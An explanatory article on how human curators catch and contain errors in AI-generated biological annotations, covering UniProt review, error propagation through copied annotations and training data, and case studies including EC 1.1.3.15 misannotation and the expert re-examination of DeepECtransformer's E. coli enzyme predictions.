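# How human curators catch and contain errors in AI-generated biological annotations

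## What is a biological annotation, and who checks it?

A biological annotation is a statement about a gene, protein, dataset or other biological object, recorded with its evidence and source. "This protein is a kinase" is an annotation, and so is "these cells came from a mouse of strain C57BL/6J". Biologists depend on annotations because they can learn very little from a raw sequence alone. Public databases store them in fixed vocabularies so programs can search and compare millions at once. Machine-learning models now propose many of these annotations, and trained biologists called curators check some of them.

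### One protein's record

UniProt, the main public database of protein sequences and functions, lists the human enzyme BLVRB (accession number P30043) as a flavin reductase. Even this name is an annotation, because it is a claim about what the protein does.

Enzymes usually also have an EC number, a four-part code for the reaction they catalyse. The code for this flavin reductase is 1.5.1.30. The first 1 stands for reactions that move electrons from one molecule to another, the 5 narrows down the chemical group, the second 1 narrows down the helper molecule, and the 30 identifies the individual reaction. When biologists know only the general type of reaction, they leave the last part blank. An EC number can be wrong in any of its four parts, and a mistake in the first is much worse than one in the last.

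The Gene Ontology (GO), which covers more than enzymes, is a shared vocabulary of 39,906 terms (Gene Ontology Consortium, 2025, *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026*). Its terms describe molecular functions (what a gene product does), cellular components (where it does it) and biological processes (what larger job it serves). For BLVRB these would be reducing flavins, the fluid interior of the cell, and the breakdown of heme, the iron-carrying part of haemoglobin. Each GO annotation links one gene product to one term, so a full description takes several annotations. Because the terms form a hierarchy, anyone who assigns "DNA-binding transcription factor activity" also asserts the broader term "transcription regulator activity".

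BLVRB's record has changed as well. Biologists knew the enzyme for its part in breaking down heme in the fetal liver. A paper then showed that it also attaches a nitric oxide group to certain other proteins, which inhibits insulin signalling. *UniProt: the Universal Protein Knowledgebase in 2025* (UniProt Consortium, 2024) reports that curators edited four protein records in response: they wrote a text summary, added GO terms, created new entries for the reaction steps, and marked the affected sites on three target proteins.

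A complete GO annotation also contains its evidence and its source. Wood, Jeffryes and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering biological knowledgebases*, give an example from PomBase, the database for fission yeast:

| Part of the annotation | Content |
|---|---|
| Gene product | Histone H2A alpha (gene *hta1*), a protein that packages DNA |
| GO term | Chromatin-protein adaptor activity (GO:0140463) |
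| Partner | Crb2, a protein that the histone recruits when DNA is damaged |
| Evidence code | IMP, "inferred from mutant phenotype" |
| Source | The paper with PubMed number 24806815 |

The evidence code shows how someone established the link. IMP means that researchers altered the gene and watched what changed. IBA, "inferred from biological ancestor", marks a function that curators assigned by modelling how a protein family evolved, starting from experiments on at least one member. IEA marks an annotation that a computer inferred. The same evolutionary reasoning can appear under either code, because the Gene Ontology Consortium uses IBA for the 144 organisms in its family trees and IEA when a program extends the trees to other genomes. IEA also covers several quite different programs, so a reader has to check the reference field to find out which one produced an annotation.

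That field is part of the annotation's provenance, the record of where a statement came from. According to *Exploring protein glycosylation across GlyGen, UniProtKB, and related knowledgebases for data integration*, UniProt users can trace each statement to a publication, a transfer rule or an algorithm. Checkers need provenance to have something to check an annotation against, though an annotation with provenance can still be wrong.

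### Reviewed and unreviewed entries

UniProt keeps its protein records in two sections. In Swiss-Prot, the reviewed section, an expert curator has added and evaluated the information in each entry. In TrEMBL, the unreviewed section, automated systems annotate the entries.

The reviewed section is small. Expasy's *UniProtKB/Swiss-Prot protein knowledgebase release 2026_04 statistics* (2026) list 576,073 entries as of 4 November 2026, drawn from 314,855 distinct references. Only 332 sequences were new since the previous release.

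The unreviewed section is hundreds of times larger, though UniProt has been shrinking it. Laboratories keep depositing near-identical genomes of the same species, and each adds thousands of redundant proteins. UniProt's *Capturing the Diversity of Life* (2025) described a plan to keep the proteins of "reference proteomes", the one or few protein sets that best represent each species, and drop most of the others. Reviewed entries stay regardless, as do unreviewed entries with an experimental GO annotation or other valuable data, such as a 3D structure.

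UniProt (2026) still counted 202,556,314 unreviewed entries in its January release. In *A novel method to select Reference Proteomes in UniProt*, Raposo, Martinez Marin and colleagues (2026) report that the new policy has applied in full since release 2026_02, and that the database has lost 43% of its proteins since the reorganisation began. In *UniProt data pruning and the growing invisibility of the dark proteome*, Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder (2026), who worked outside UniProt, classified every entry present on 20 January 2026 and found 141,148,902 that UniProt meant to keep. The two results are consistent, since a 43% cut from the roughly 253 million proteins of mid-2025 leaves about 144 million. Both figures only approximate today's size, because in August Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder still found some entries that UniProt had listed for removal. On either figure, about one entry in 250 is reviewed.

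UniProt chose which proteomes to keep based on their completeness and how well they represent a species. It did not test whether any particular annotation was right, so the cut was not a correction of errors. The removed sequences are still in UniParc, UniProt's archive, which lacks the main database's detailed annotation.

In Swiss-Prot, "reviewed" means that a curator has evaluated an entry's contents, which may include computational predictions as well as experimental results. Expasy also grades the evidence that each protein exists, and for 66.9% of reviewed entries that evidence is similarity to a known protein. This grade does not measure how well the protein's function has been established. Entries can still change after review. The November release revised annotations in 506,048 reviewed entries, presumably most of them in bulk.

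Humans also contribute to the unreviewed section, but indirectly. UniProt's UniRule system sorts proteins into families and copies experimentally verified annotations onto unstudied members, following rules that experts review. A second system derives its rules automatically. The UniProt Consortium reports that, when given a new set of protein-family signatures, this system generated 9,141 rules and almost 120 million predictions for over 20 million sequences. A person can examine a rule and perhaps a sample of its predictions, but nobody reads all 120 million.

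### What "AI-generated annotation" covers

People use "biological annotation" for four kinds of product: labels predicted from sequence, facts extracted from papers, written summaries, and descriptions of datasets. They differ mostly in what a checker can compare them with.

A model that predicts labels from sequence takes a protein's amino acid sequence and outputs a name, a GO term, an EC number or the position of an active site. ProtNLM, which Google Research developed and UniProt uses to name proteins, works this way. If no paper about the protein exists, the curator can only weigh the prediction against related proteins and general biology. The predictions can also be unreliable. UniProt once invited machine-learning groups to predict where proteins bind metals, because about 17% of curated proteins had recorded metal-binding sites, compared with 3% of unreviewed ones. According to the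 UniProt Consortium, every group's predictions contained a high number of false positives. A later open competition on predicting GO terms went better.

In fact extraction, a program finds the genes, chemicals or cells that a paper mentions, links each mention to a database identifier, and proposes a relation between them, for example that a certain enzyme acts on a certain substrate. The curator can check the proposed relation against the paper. Text-mining researchers also use the word "annotation", but they usually mean the labelling of words in a passage, which can confuse newcomers. Wood and colleagues point out that many of these labels are irrelevant to a database, which needs only the biologically meaningful links and their evidence. A program can label every gene name in an article correctly and still produce nothing that a curator could enter in the database.

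Large language models can also write short summaries of what is known about a gene or protein. In 2024 the UniProt Consortium was running pilot projects to test whether such models could produce a "first-pass" summary of the relevant papers, both for unreviewed entries and as a supplement to reviewed ones. It was also exploring whether to ask the papers' authors to review the machine-written drafts. A summary is harder to check than a single GO term because it combines several claims in fluent prose, and the checker has to separate them and find the support for each.

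Descriptions of datasets are annotations of experiments. A laboratory that deposits its measurements in a public repository states the species, tissue, cell line or mouse strain they came from. Depositors often write this in their own words, and a model can convert the wording into standard terms, such as an identifier from Cellosaurus, a catalogue of cell lines. Sometimes the original text is too vague. "C57BL/6 mice" could mean C57BL/6J or C57BL/6N, two substrains with known genetic differences. If the depositor didn't specify which, a model's choice between them is a guess, and a curator with only the same text can't do better.

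### The curators

Curators are biologists who read papers in full, work out which genes, proteins or cells an experiment concerned, and record the findings in a database's vocabulary. They have to know the biology, the vocabulary, and what the database's users need. The work can also be slow, since a single paper can yield many annotations. The fission yeast paper behind the histone example yielded 50.

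Wood and colleagues, citing a 2022 paper by de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues, put the number of full-time professional curators doing this work at about 100 to 200 worldwide. The figure covers databases that systematically extract experimental results from the literature, and excludes part-time contributors and the staff who process deposits at data repositories. If 200 curators divided UniProt's remaining unreviewed entries equally, each would have roughly 700,000.

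The literature is a slightly more manageable load than those entries. Most biomedical papers contain nothing for a curator to record. At most 2 to 3% of those in PubMed, the standard index, suit UniProt. Wood and colleagues suppose that 3 to 6% might suit at least one database, and put that at two to three million papers. Their estimate looks a little high, because 3 to 6% of the 37 million article records they cite from Europe PMC, a similar index, is between 1.1 and 2.2 million. Curators have already dealt with a good share of these papers, but the pace is modest. The Gene Ontology Consortium reports new experimental annotations from roughly 15,000 papers over three years, or about 5,000 a year.

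Outside researchers help a little. By mid-2024 they had sent UniProt 3,967 submissions through a public form, which led to updates for 3,504 proteins. A UniProt curator reviewed every submission, so even volunteered annotations take up the same few people's time. This shortage of curators is the main reason databases want AI assistance, and also the reason curators can't examine everything the AI produces.

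### Catching an error and containing it

One common check is the sanity check, a quick test of whether a label is possible given known biology and the database's rules. If a record gives a cultured sample's species as mouse and its cell line as HeLa, at least one of the two is wrong, because HeLa cells come from a human tumour. A program can flag this conflict from the record alone.

In expert review, a curator judges whether the evidence supports the label, then accepts, corrects or rejects it. A sanity check of the histone annotation could confirm that GO:0140463 is a current term, that the evidence code comes with a publication, and that yeast has chromatin. All of this would still be true if the cited paper had reported its result for a different histone. To rule that out, someone has to open the paper and see which gene the researchers mutated.

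Either check can catch an error, which here means stopping it before the database releases the annotation. A check's catch rate is the share of wrong labels it stops, which is separate from the model's accuracy. If a model gets 950 of 1,000 labels right and a curator rejects 40 of the 50 wrong ones, the model's accuracy is 95% and the curator's catch rate is 80%. The accuracy alone is not enough to work out how many errors reach the public.

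Containing the ten errors that get through means limiting how far they spread after release and withdrawing them from the places they have already reached. Editing the original record is only part of this, because other databases import annotations, programs transfer them to related proteins (over a billion Gene Ontology annotations are based on about 1.2 million experimental ones), and developers train new models on them. The Gene Ontology Consortium also keeps its past releases available for download so that researchers can reproduce old analyses, and an annotation that a curator deletes today remains in those files.

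## How does one wrong annotation become many?

Biologists have tested very few proteins directly. *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions* puts the share of UniProt proteins linked to experimental data at anywhere from under 0.5% to 15%. The rest get their annotations from other records, so a mistake in one record can spread to thousands of others. This can happen when programs copy the mistake to similar proteins, a rule applies it to a whole family, another database imports it, or developers train a new model on it.

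### Copying between similar proteins

The simplest way for an error to spread starts when a laboratory sequences a new gene. A program searches the databases for known proteins that resemble the gene's product and copies the annotation of a close match. This usually works, because proteins with similar sequences tend to share an ancestor and often do the same job. *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network* (Goudey, Geard and colleagues, 2022) points out that this method relies on two assumptions: that the existing annotation is right, and that the two proteins are similar enough to share it. If the proteins are too different, the copy can be wrong even though the original is right, an error biologists call over-prediction. Copies can also become outdated when a curator corrects the original and nobody updates them.

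It is usually hard to tell whether two records agree because one was copied from the other, but in one case a typing error revealed the copying. *Annotation inconsistencies beyond sequence similarity-based function prediction* describes 99 protein entries with the misspelling "Putaitve" (for "putative", meaning presumed). Of these, 62 fell into eight families of similar sequences, as one would expect if programs had copied the word between related proteins. Database staff later corrected many of the early entries, but Goudey and colleagues still found the misspelling in 83 records in GenBank, a public archive of DNA sequences, and in 46 in RefSeq, a more selective collection drawn from such archives. The misspelling did little harm, but a wrong function can spread the same way.

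A wrong label can also mislead a program about a protein whose own label is right. *Probabilistic annotation of protein sequences based on functional classifications* gives an example from Swiss-Prot, UniProt's reviewed section. A statistical method assigned the protein P94598 to EC 1.4.1.4 with a probability of 1, although Swiss-Prot correctly listed it under 1.4.1.3. The high probability reflected P94598's strong resemblance to another protein, P95544, which Swiss-Prot wrongly listed under 1.4.1.4. The publication behind the P95544 entry showed that the protein belonged to 1.4.1.3. Once the researchers corrected the entry, the method classified P94598 correctly.

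Human curators can pass on errors too. *Ureidoglycolate hydrolase, amidohydrolase, lyase* traces a wrong EC number for the *E. coli* protein AllA. The curator who wrote its Swiss-Prot record followed the source paper closely on other points, but gave the enzyme the code 3.5.3.19, probably because that code was already assigned to a related protein, DAL3, in the database. The correct code for both proteins is 4.3.2.3, so even the first digit was wrong. Several papers described the enzymes correctly, yet the mistake lasted about 20 years and 90 database releases.

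### Rules and family trees

An error in a reviewed entry can do more damage than one in an unreviewed entry, because UniProt's automatic systems learn from the reviewed section, Swiss-Prot. One of these systems, ARBA (Association-Rule-Based Annotator), derives its own rules from Swiss-Prot records that have manual annotations, according to UniProt's *Electronic Gene Ontology annotations created by ARBA machine learning models* (2021). It looks for combinations of protein family and type of organism that go with a particular label, then gives that label to unreviewed proteins with the same combination. ARBA had about 23,000 such models when UniProt (2020) introduced it.

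The 9,141 rules that *UniProt* reports also came from ARBA, and each produced about 13,000 predictions on average. A single wrong entry might create a bad rule in a family with only two or three reviewed members, but probably not in a large, well-studied family, where the other entries outnumber it. A bad rule is easier to fix than 13,000 unconnected copies of an error, because UniProt can change the rule and run it again.

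Curators write other rules themselves. In the HAMAP collection, which covers protein families, each rule lists its "templates", the entries that supplied its annotation. A curator who doubts the rule can go back to those entries. HAMAP enters "None" as the template when no paper has characterised any protein in the family.

In the Gene Ontology's family trees, curators mark the branches where they think a family gained or lost a function, and the proteins further down inherit the result. A program called TreeGrafter extends the trees to other genomes. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* reports that UniProt has applied it to all its proteomes and that the US National Center for Biotechnology Information has applied it to every eukaryotic genome in RefSeq (eukaryotes include animals, plants and fungi). If a curator puts a function too far up a tree, it reaches proteins that never had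 it. However, curators build each tree from experiments on several organisms, so they are more likely to notice one odd result than a program that copies from the nearest match.

### Import by other databases

A single submission can create records in several places. Suppose a laboratory deposits a bacterial gene in GenBank with the wrong function. GenBank's companion protein collection gets a record with the submitter's annotation. UniProt creates an unreviewed entry, and RefSeq may make another after running its own annotation program. Any of these records can later be used to annotate new sequences. A biologist who finds the same function in three databases may take the agreement as confirmation, even though all three databases got the function from one laboratory.

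Corrections spread less reliably than errors. Only the original submitter can correct a GenBank record, and programs that copied from it may not have recorded the source. Goudey and colleagues checked 123 million bacterial records in GenBank and found structured information about the annotation's source in 73%. About 10% of those, or 9 million records, relied on a source that a database had since removed or merged. Some of those sources were probably just duplicates, so this is not a count of errors, but it shows how often an annotation remains after its source record is gone. The source is even harder to trace for the other 27%.

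### What 1.2 million experiments support

The June 2025 totals that Wood and colleagues cite include over 800 inferred GO annotations for each experimental one, which gives an idea of how far copying can go. The ratio is probably lower now because UniProt has since dropped many of its proteins.

The copies are very unevenly distributed, so we can't assume that each experimental error gets copied 800 times. The function of an enzyme found in nearly all bacteria may be copied to a huge number of proteins, while a function peculiar to fission yeast may not be copied at all. Several experiments can also support the same inferred annotation, so if one turns out to be wrong, the others may still justify it. The ratio also doesn't measure over-prediction. Even if all 1.2 million experimental annotations were right, programs could still copy some of them to proteins that do something else.

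### How errors build up

*Modeling the percolation of annotation errors in a database of protein sequences* (Gilks, Audit and colleagues, 2002) was the first formal treatment of chains of misannotation, in which a protein receives a wrong label from a similar protein and then becomes the source for the next. The group developed a probabilistic framework for how these errors spread through a database and applied it to a simple model of one. In *Percolation of annotation errors through hierarchically structured protein sequence databases* (2005), they applied the theory to hierarchical databases and compared the quality at different levels.

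A much simpler calculation shows the basic effect. Suppose 2% of the original annotations are wrong, and each transfer has a 5% chance of introducing an error. If a wrong label always stays wrong, the share still correct after *n* transfers is

0.98 × 0.95ⁿ

This gives 93% correct after one transfer, 88% after two and about 76% after five. Most of the loss comes from the copying, since even with perfect sources only 77% would be correct after five transfers. Halving the transfer error to 2.5% would raise the share to 86%. Shortening the chain would help even more. If all five proteins took their label directly from the original, each would have a 93% chance of being right. This is a good reason for UniProt to copy only experimentally verified annotations in its expert-reviewed rules.

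The calculation leaves out several things that happen in real databases. A second error can restore the right label, though this is unlikely when there are thousands of labels. A curator can also correct the third protein's label, in which case later copies will start from the right label but earlier copies will stay unchanged.

The chain also has no branches, whereas in practice one record may supply hundreds of others. If that record is wrong, the others are likely to be wrong too. Branching therefore clusters errors, without necessarily changing the average error rate. A database could be 76% correct overall and still have some families in which nearly every entry is wrong.

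The 2% and 5% are only illustrations, and real rates may be much higher. In *Estimating the annotation error rate of curated GO database sequence annotations*, Jones, Brown and Baumann (2007) estimated an error rate of 49% for annotations that curators had made using sequence similarity, and 13 to 18% for the others. Their method was indirect: they added artificial errors at known rates and measured how this affected agreement between the annotations of similar sequences. Their data came from March 2006, so the estimate is weak evidence about the Gene Ontology today.

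### EC 1.1.3.15 in the laboratory

Researchers have to test proteins to find out how many annotations are wrong. *Discovery of Two Novel Oxidases Using a High‐Throughput Activity Screen* reports tests on 56 purified enzymes that databases had assigned to a group of oxidase classes. Of these, 46 showed no activity, even on the substance they were supposed to act on. This result led the researchers to study a single class in detail.

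In *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation*, Rembeza and Engqvist (2021) studied EC 1.1.3.15, the S-2-hydroxyacid oxidases, which take electrons from small acids such as lactate and pass them to oxygen. In 2017 the enzyme database BRENDA listed 1,058 distinct sequences in the class. Only 17 had been tested experimentally or had a curated record with experimental evidence, and 14 of those came from eukaryotes, although over 90% of the class was bacterial. Of the others, 79% shared less than a quarter of their sequence with the nearest characterised enzyme.

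The researchers picked 122 sequences to represent the diversity of the class, ordered synthetic genes for them, and used *E. coli* to make the proteins. Only 65 of the proteins were soluble. The researchers tested each one with six acids and measured hydrogen peroxide, which forms when an enzyme passes electrons to oxygen.

The results depended heavily on whether a protein had a particular domain, or distinct section, found in all the previously characterised enzymes in the class. Of the 24 tested proteins with this domain, 14 were active on the expected range of acids. The 41 without it did much worse. Six oxidised only L-2-hydroxyglutarate, which is odd for a class whose known members accept many acids, and another 29 were inactive or showed no consistent preference.

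Rembeza and Engqvist then tried to find out what these 29 proteins did. They were able to purify 22 and tested them as dehydrogenases, enzymes that pass electrons to something other than oxygen. Together with the L-2-hydroxyglutarate result, these tests confirmed four activities that didn't match the label. When they compared four enzymes directly, the reaction ran 50 to 100 times faster with a dye accepting the electrons than with oxygen. The first test was so sensitive that it had still detected a trace of oxidase activity. Someone who tested only for the predicted function could have taken that trace as confirmation of a wrong label.

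From the laboratory results, they inferred that at least 78% of the class was misannotated. Nobody tested all 1,058 proteins, and the 78% is the share of sequences without the usual domain. Some of the inactive proteins may have folded badly in *E. coli*, so a failed test is weaker evidence of misannotation than a confirmed alternative activity. On the other hand, the 78% excludes all the proteins that have the domain, and 10 of the 24 tested from that group were also inactive.

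The class's annotations then got worse as it grew. It went from 1,058 sequences to 1,659 by 2019. (The paper gives the earlier size as 601, but that must be the number added, since 1,058 and 601 make 1,659.) The number with the usual domain fell by 11, so the growth came from sequences without it. The group that included the L-2-hydroxyglutarate enzymes rose from 379 to 650. Another group, in which one tested protein had turned out to process glycerol-3-phosphate, rose from 24 to 220. Rembeza and Engqvist estimated that 87% of the class was misannotated in 2019. *Annotation Error in Public Databases* (Schnoes, Brown and colleagues, 2009) had already reported errors accumulating in other enzyme families.

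The original mistakes may have come from experiments. The biochemists who discovered L-2-hydroxyglutarate dehydrogenase mistook it for an oxidase, which put it in EC 1.1.3.15. Biochemists also first thought an *E. coli* protein was a glycolate oxidase and gave it the code 1.1.3.1, a class later merged into 1.1.3.15. Both errors could then have spread to the annotations of similar proteins. Rembeza and Engqvist call this speculation, but it fits the groups they found.

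How the errors reached BRENDA is clearer. Its staff extract experimental results from papers by hand, but import predicted annotations from UniProt. UniProt's unreviewed section accepts annotations from the laboratories that submit genomes, and its own prediction system corrects only some of them. Rembeza and Engqvist therefore think the class was probably misannotated about as often in UniProt.

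Better information already existed in published papers, which described each of the four alternative activities in a related protein. Only one of those papers proposed transferring the annotation, and UniProt then corrected its entry for the *E. coli* protein concerned. The databases did not record the other proteins as experimentally tested, so programs had no reliable entry to copy from.

*Annotating the microbial dark matter with HiFi-NN* reports similar results from a newer prediction model, which left 86% of the 2017 sequences and 90% of the 2019 ones without the label EC 1.1.3.15. This is weaker evidence than a laboratory test, because a model can miss a correct label.

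EC 1.1.3.15 is probably an extreme case. Across all of BRENDA, Rembeza and Engqvist found that about 18% of enzymes shared less than 25% of their sequence with the nearest characterised member of their class. Goudey and colleagues repeated the analysis on 10.6 million bacterial proteins, using a more sensitive comparison, and found that 19% fell below a threshold of 35%. These proteins are worth checking, but neither figure is an error rate, because some distant relatives have the same function.

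### Predicted labels as training data

Machine learning can also spread errors, because a model can learn from annotations that an earlier program produced. *Multi-Modal CLIP-Informed Protein Editing* describes a model whose developers collected protein descriptions from UniProt in January 2024. They downloaded 570,420 reviewed entries and about 251 million unreviewed ones, so a curator had checked only about one in 440.

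*GAC-BiT-CNN* describes a model for recognising methyltransferases (enzymes that attach a small chemical group to other molecules) and explains why the kind of error matters. Only 5.7% of the model's positive examples were reviewed. Random mistakes in the rest would act as noise and generally make the model look worse. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous. If an older program has mislabelled a whole protein family, the new model can learn the mistake as a pattern and then score well on test data that contain the same mistake. The developers used a separate set of curated proteins, which reduces this risk.

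A model can also score lower on a test because it leaves out automatic labels. *AlphaFunctor* (2026) describes a model trained on Swiss-Prot annotations, which exclude most automatic ones. It scored lower against QuickGO, a GO browser that includes many automatic annotations, partly because it used outdated terms and partly because it didn't predict terms that other programs had assigned. Retraining the model on the larger set would probably bring its predictions closer to QuickGO, but might also lower the quality of its training labels.

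If developers repeatedly train each new model on the output of the one before, the result can be what machine-learning researchers call model collapse, in which rare cases gradually disappear. In biology, these could be functions that only a few proteins have. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), which summarises earlier work, notes that the outcome depends on the quality of the first model, the share of real data that developers keep, and how the training set grows. According to *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026), checking the synthetic data well enough can also reduce the damage.

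Biological databases have some protection against this spread of errors, since they keep their experimental annotations and mark them with evidence codes. Developers can train on those annotations alone. Pop, Attwood and colleagues (2025), in *Biological databases in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, say it is unclear whether developers routinely use this information. They also say the extent of model collapse in biological classification has not been explored.

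The closest recent measurement comes from image recognition. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) examined datasets derived from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It took images on which two AI models agreed and compared the agreed label with the recorded one. These labels differed 1.7 to 5.8 times as often in the derived datasets as in a re-checked version of ImageNet, which suggests that the derived datasets had inherited errors and added more. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for successive generations of protein models.

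Pop and colleagues think that database errors have so far done only limited harm to computational biology. Errors may cancel out or get lost among much larger amounts of correct data, and careful follow-up experiments catch some of them, though at considerable cost. But they point out that few people have tried to count the errors systematically, so the damage may be greater than biologists realise.

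## What mistakes do AI annotators make?

Some mistakes by AI annotators are obvious to a biologist, while others look just like good annotations. The best-documented examples of both come from the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, for which biologists checked 453 of one model's EC number predictions by hand and judged 54% of them wrong. Language models also make other kinds of mistakes, such as repeating findings that biologists have since abandoned.

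### DeepECtransformer's predictions

*E. coli* is one of the most studied organisms, but biologists still haven't fully characterised about 30% of its genes. In *Functional annotation of enzyme-encoding genes using deep learning with transformer layers*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023) ran a model called DeepECtransformer on 1,569 of the poorly understood proteins, and it assigned EC numbers to 464 of them.

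The model passes a protein's amino acid sequence through a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. Further layers turn the result into a score from 0 to 1 for each of 2,802 EC numbers. The model assigns every EC number whose score exceeds that number's own threshold. If no score is high enough, a second program searches Swiss-Prot for a similar enzyme and copies its EC number.

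Kim and colleagues collected about 22 million enzyme sequences, almost all from UniProt's unreviewed section, and held back a tenth of them for testing. They compared the model with two older tools on about two million of the test proteins. The EC numbers the model assigned matched the recorded ones 97% of the time, and it found 95% of all the recorded ones. It did worse on EC numbers with few training sequences.

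These scores are weak evidence of accuracy on uncharacterised proteins. Most of the recorded labels came from automatic annotation, so the test partly measured agreement with older programs. Because the sequences were split at random, many test proteins probably also had close relatives in the training set.

The team therefore tested three of the *E. coli* predictions in the laboratory. They randomly picked YgfF, YciO and YjdM from 179 proteins that were likely to dissolve well and that had a complete EC number only from DeepECtransformer. The model had put the three in different enzyme classes, and each carried out its predicted reaction in the test tube. Another experiment confirmed the model's prediction that an algal protein was a malate dehydrogenase, correcting an older UniProt entry that listed it as a lactate dehydrogenase.

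Kim and colleagues wrote that the other predictions still needed experiments, and offered them as candidates for further review. KAIST, the Korean institute where most of the team worked, was less cautious and announced the result as the discovery of 464 enzymes.

### The re-examination

According to *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored* (Thomas, 2025), the microbiologist Valérie de Crécy-Lagard happened to have studied the protein YciO more than a decade earlier, and saw at once that its predicted function was wrong. She and her colleagues then checked the other predictions and reported the results in *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions*.

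They looked up each protein in UniProt and several other databases, and used PaperBLAST to find papers about it or similar proteins. They counted a prediction as wrong if the literature showed that the protein had a different function, if *E. coli* was known to lack the predicted function, or if another protein performed the predicted function and experiments had ruled out a backup for it. They also rejected EC numbers that the model had repeated implausibly often.

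| What the experts found | Predictions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| UniProt already had the same function | 136 | Correct, not new |
| UniProt already had a more precise annotation | 27 | Correct, but vague |
| Papers that UniProt had missed confirmed the function | 3 | Correct and new |
| The evidence could not settle the question | 42 | Uncertain |
| Evidence contradicted the prediction, and a related protein had misled the model | 42 | Wrong |
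| Evidence contradicted the prediction in some other way | 77 | Wrong |
| The model had repeated the same EC number implausibly often | 126 | Wrong |

Of the predictions, 166 were correct, 245 were wrong and 42 were uncertain. Only three were both correct and new to UniProt. Many of the other correct ones may have been recall. Of the 121 predictions that matched an EC number in UniProt's August 2024 release, 87% were already in the release that supplied the training data.

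The evidence against some of the 245 predictions is stronger than the evidence against others. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues found published evidence against the predicted function for 119 of them, or 26% of the full set of predictions. The other 126 were repetitions, and an analysis of the proteins' families showed that most of these were errors, so a few may be correct. One team made all the judgements, and another might have judged some predictions differently.

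Other accounts of the case give different numbers. Thomas, who drew on the preprint, reports 135 known functions and 148 repetitions. Wood and colleagues give the total as 295, the number of proteins whose complete EC number came only from DeepECtransformer. Kim and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

### The knowledge behind the corrections

The model predicted that the *E. coli* protein YjhQ makes mycothiol, a small protective molecule found in some other bacteria. *E. coli* doesn't make mycothiol, and its genome lacks the other genes needed to make it. Someone who knows the bacterium's metabolism could reject this prediction without reading any papers about YjhQ.

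The error for YrhB was harder to spot because a reviewer had to look for experiments on another protein. The model predicted that YrhB was a 6-carboxytetrahydropterin synthase, an enzyme that *E. coli* does have. However, biologists already knew that a different protein, QueD, carries out this reaction, and that mutants without QueD can't do it. If YrhB also catalyzed the reaction, those mutants should have kept some activity.

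The experts noticed the repeated EC numbers only when they looked at the whole list. The model labelled 12 proteins as histidine kinases, which bacteria use to sense their surroundings. *E. coli* has 29 annotated histidine kinases, so one more would not be surprising. But none of the 12 resembled any known histidine kinase family, and experiments had already shown that eight of them had other functions. One was FepE, which the databases list as an iron transport protein. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues suggest that the model defaults to labels that are common in its training data when the sequence provides too little information.

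Another group of errors involved paralogs, which are genes that arose when an ancestral gene was duplicated. The copies often keep similar sequences but develop different functions. For example, the model gave the protein YegV the EC number 2.7.1.92. The first three parts of the number are probably right, because YegV belongs to a family of sugar kinases. The last part specifies the sugar, and the model gave the one for the sugar that KdgK, another member of the family, acts on. A curator can only catch this kind of mistake by knowing how the family divides into subgroups, and sometimes nobody has done the experiments to find out.

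The most convincing error concerned YciO, also a paralog. The model predicted that YciO has the same function as TsaC, an enzyme that cells need to make a modified building block of transfer RNA. The two proteins have largely the same active site. The model scored this prediction 0.91, compared with 0.63 for YgfF and 0.61 for YjdM, and the parts of the sequence it relied on matched a known family of TsaC-like enzymes. YciO then also showed the predicted activity in the laboratory.

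How strong this activity looks depends on which enzyme it is compared with. Kim and colleagues compared it with a published value for the corresponding enzyme from another bacterium, *Bacillus subtilis*, and found that YciO was about 6 to 13 times as active. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues compared it with *E. coli*'s own TsaC under similar conditions and found that YciO was about 20,000 times slower. The second comparison is more relevant to what YciO does in *E. coli*, but the strongest evidence comes from living cells, where, as Thomas explains, *E. coli* can't survive without TsaC even when it makes extra YciO.

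The weak activity may be left over from the ancestor that YciO and TsaC share. YciO has a large positively charged surface that TsaC lacks, and in many species the gene for YciO sits next to one for an enzyme that processes ribosomal RNA. These clues suggest that YciO has a role in RNA metabolism, but its function is still unknown.

The experts accepted only one of the three laboratory-tested predictions. They agreed that YgfF is a glucose 1-dehydrogenase, as an existing classification of its family had suggested. They rejected the prediction for YciO. They left YjdM as uncertain because earlier work suggested that *E. coli* doesn't have the predicted activity, and in most other species the gene isn't near genes for related reactions. As with the trace of oxidase activity in EC 1.1.3.15, a positive test showed that a protein could carry out a reaction, but not that this was its function in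 the cell.

Even a correct EC number can leave out much about an enzyme. *A Two-Stage ESM-Based Machine Learning Pipeline* points out that enzymes with the same number can differ in their preferred substrates, location in the cell and biological role.

De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues also looked for warning signs of error by estimating how much each amino acid influenced a prediction. In correct predictions, a few positions usually stood out, often ones important to the enzyme's function, while in wrong predictions the influence was spread almost evenly. This difference could help curators decide what to check first, but the results are averages over whole groups of proteins. A wrong prediction can also rest on features that look biologically sensible, as it did for YciO.

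### Errors that look wrong

Language models that write descriptions make some of the same mistakes as DeepECtransformer, and others that come from writing free text. Pavlyshenko and Pavlyshenko (2026), in *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation*, trained a small language model to write a protein's species and a UniProt-style description of its function from its sequence. They tested it on 1,444 proteins that already had curated descriptions and used a larger language model to grade the results from 0 to 10.

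About 43% of the descriptions scored 0 and 13% scored 10, while only 7% scored between 4 and 6. These percentages are rough because nobody compared the grades with those of human curators. The model was small and had no information about protein structure, so stronger systems may make fewer mistakes. The study is more useful for the types of error it describes than for their frequency.

The easiest mistakes to notice are vague descriptions such as "May be involved in the regulation of cell proliferation", which the model tends to write when it doesn't recognise a protein family. A reviewer needs little special knowledge to see that such a description gives almost no information, and it is unlikely to mislead researchers. But it can make a record less informative if it replaces a better description, as the 27 vague but correct predictions for *E. coli* would have done in UniProt.

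The model also named the wrong species for about 60% of the proteins, and often chose human, which was common in its training data. Half of the descriptions that scored 10 for function still had the wrong species. In one case, the model gave a perfect description of a pig protein but assigned it to humans. This error is easy to catch because databases normally record which organism a sequence came from.

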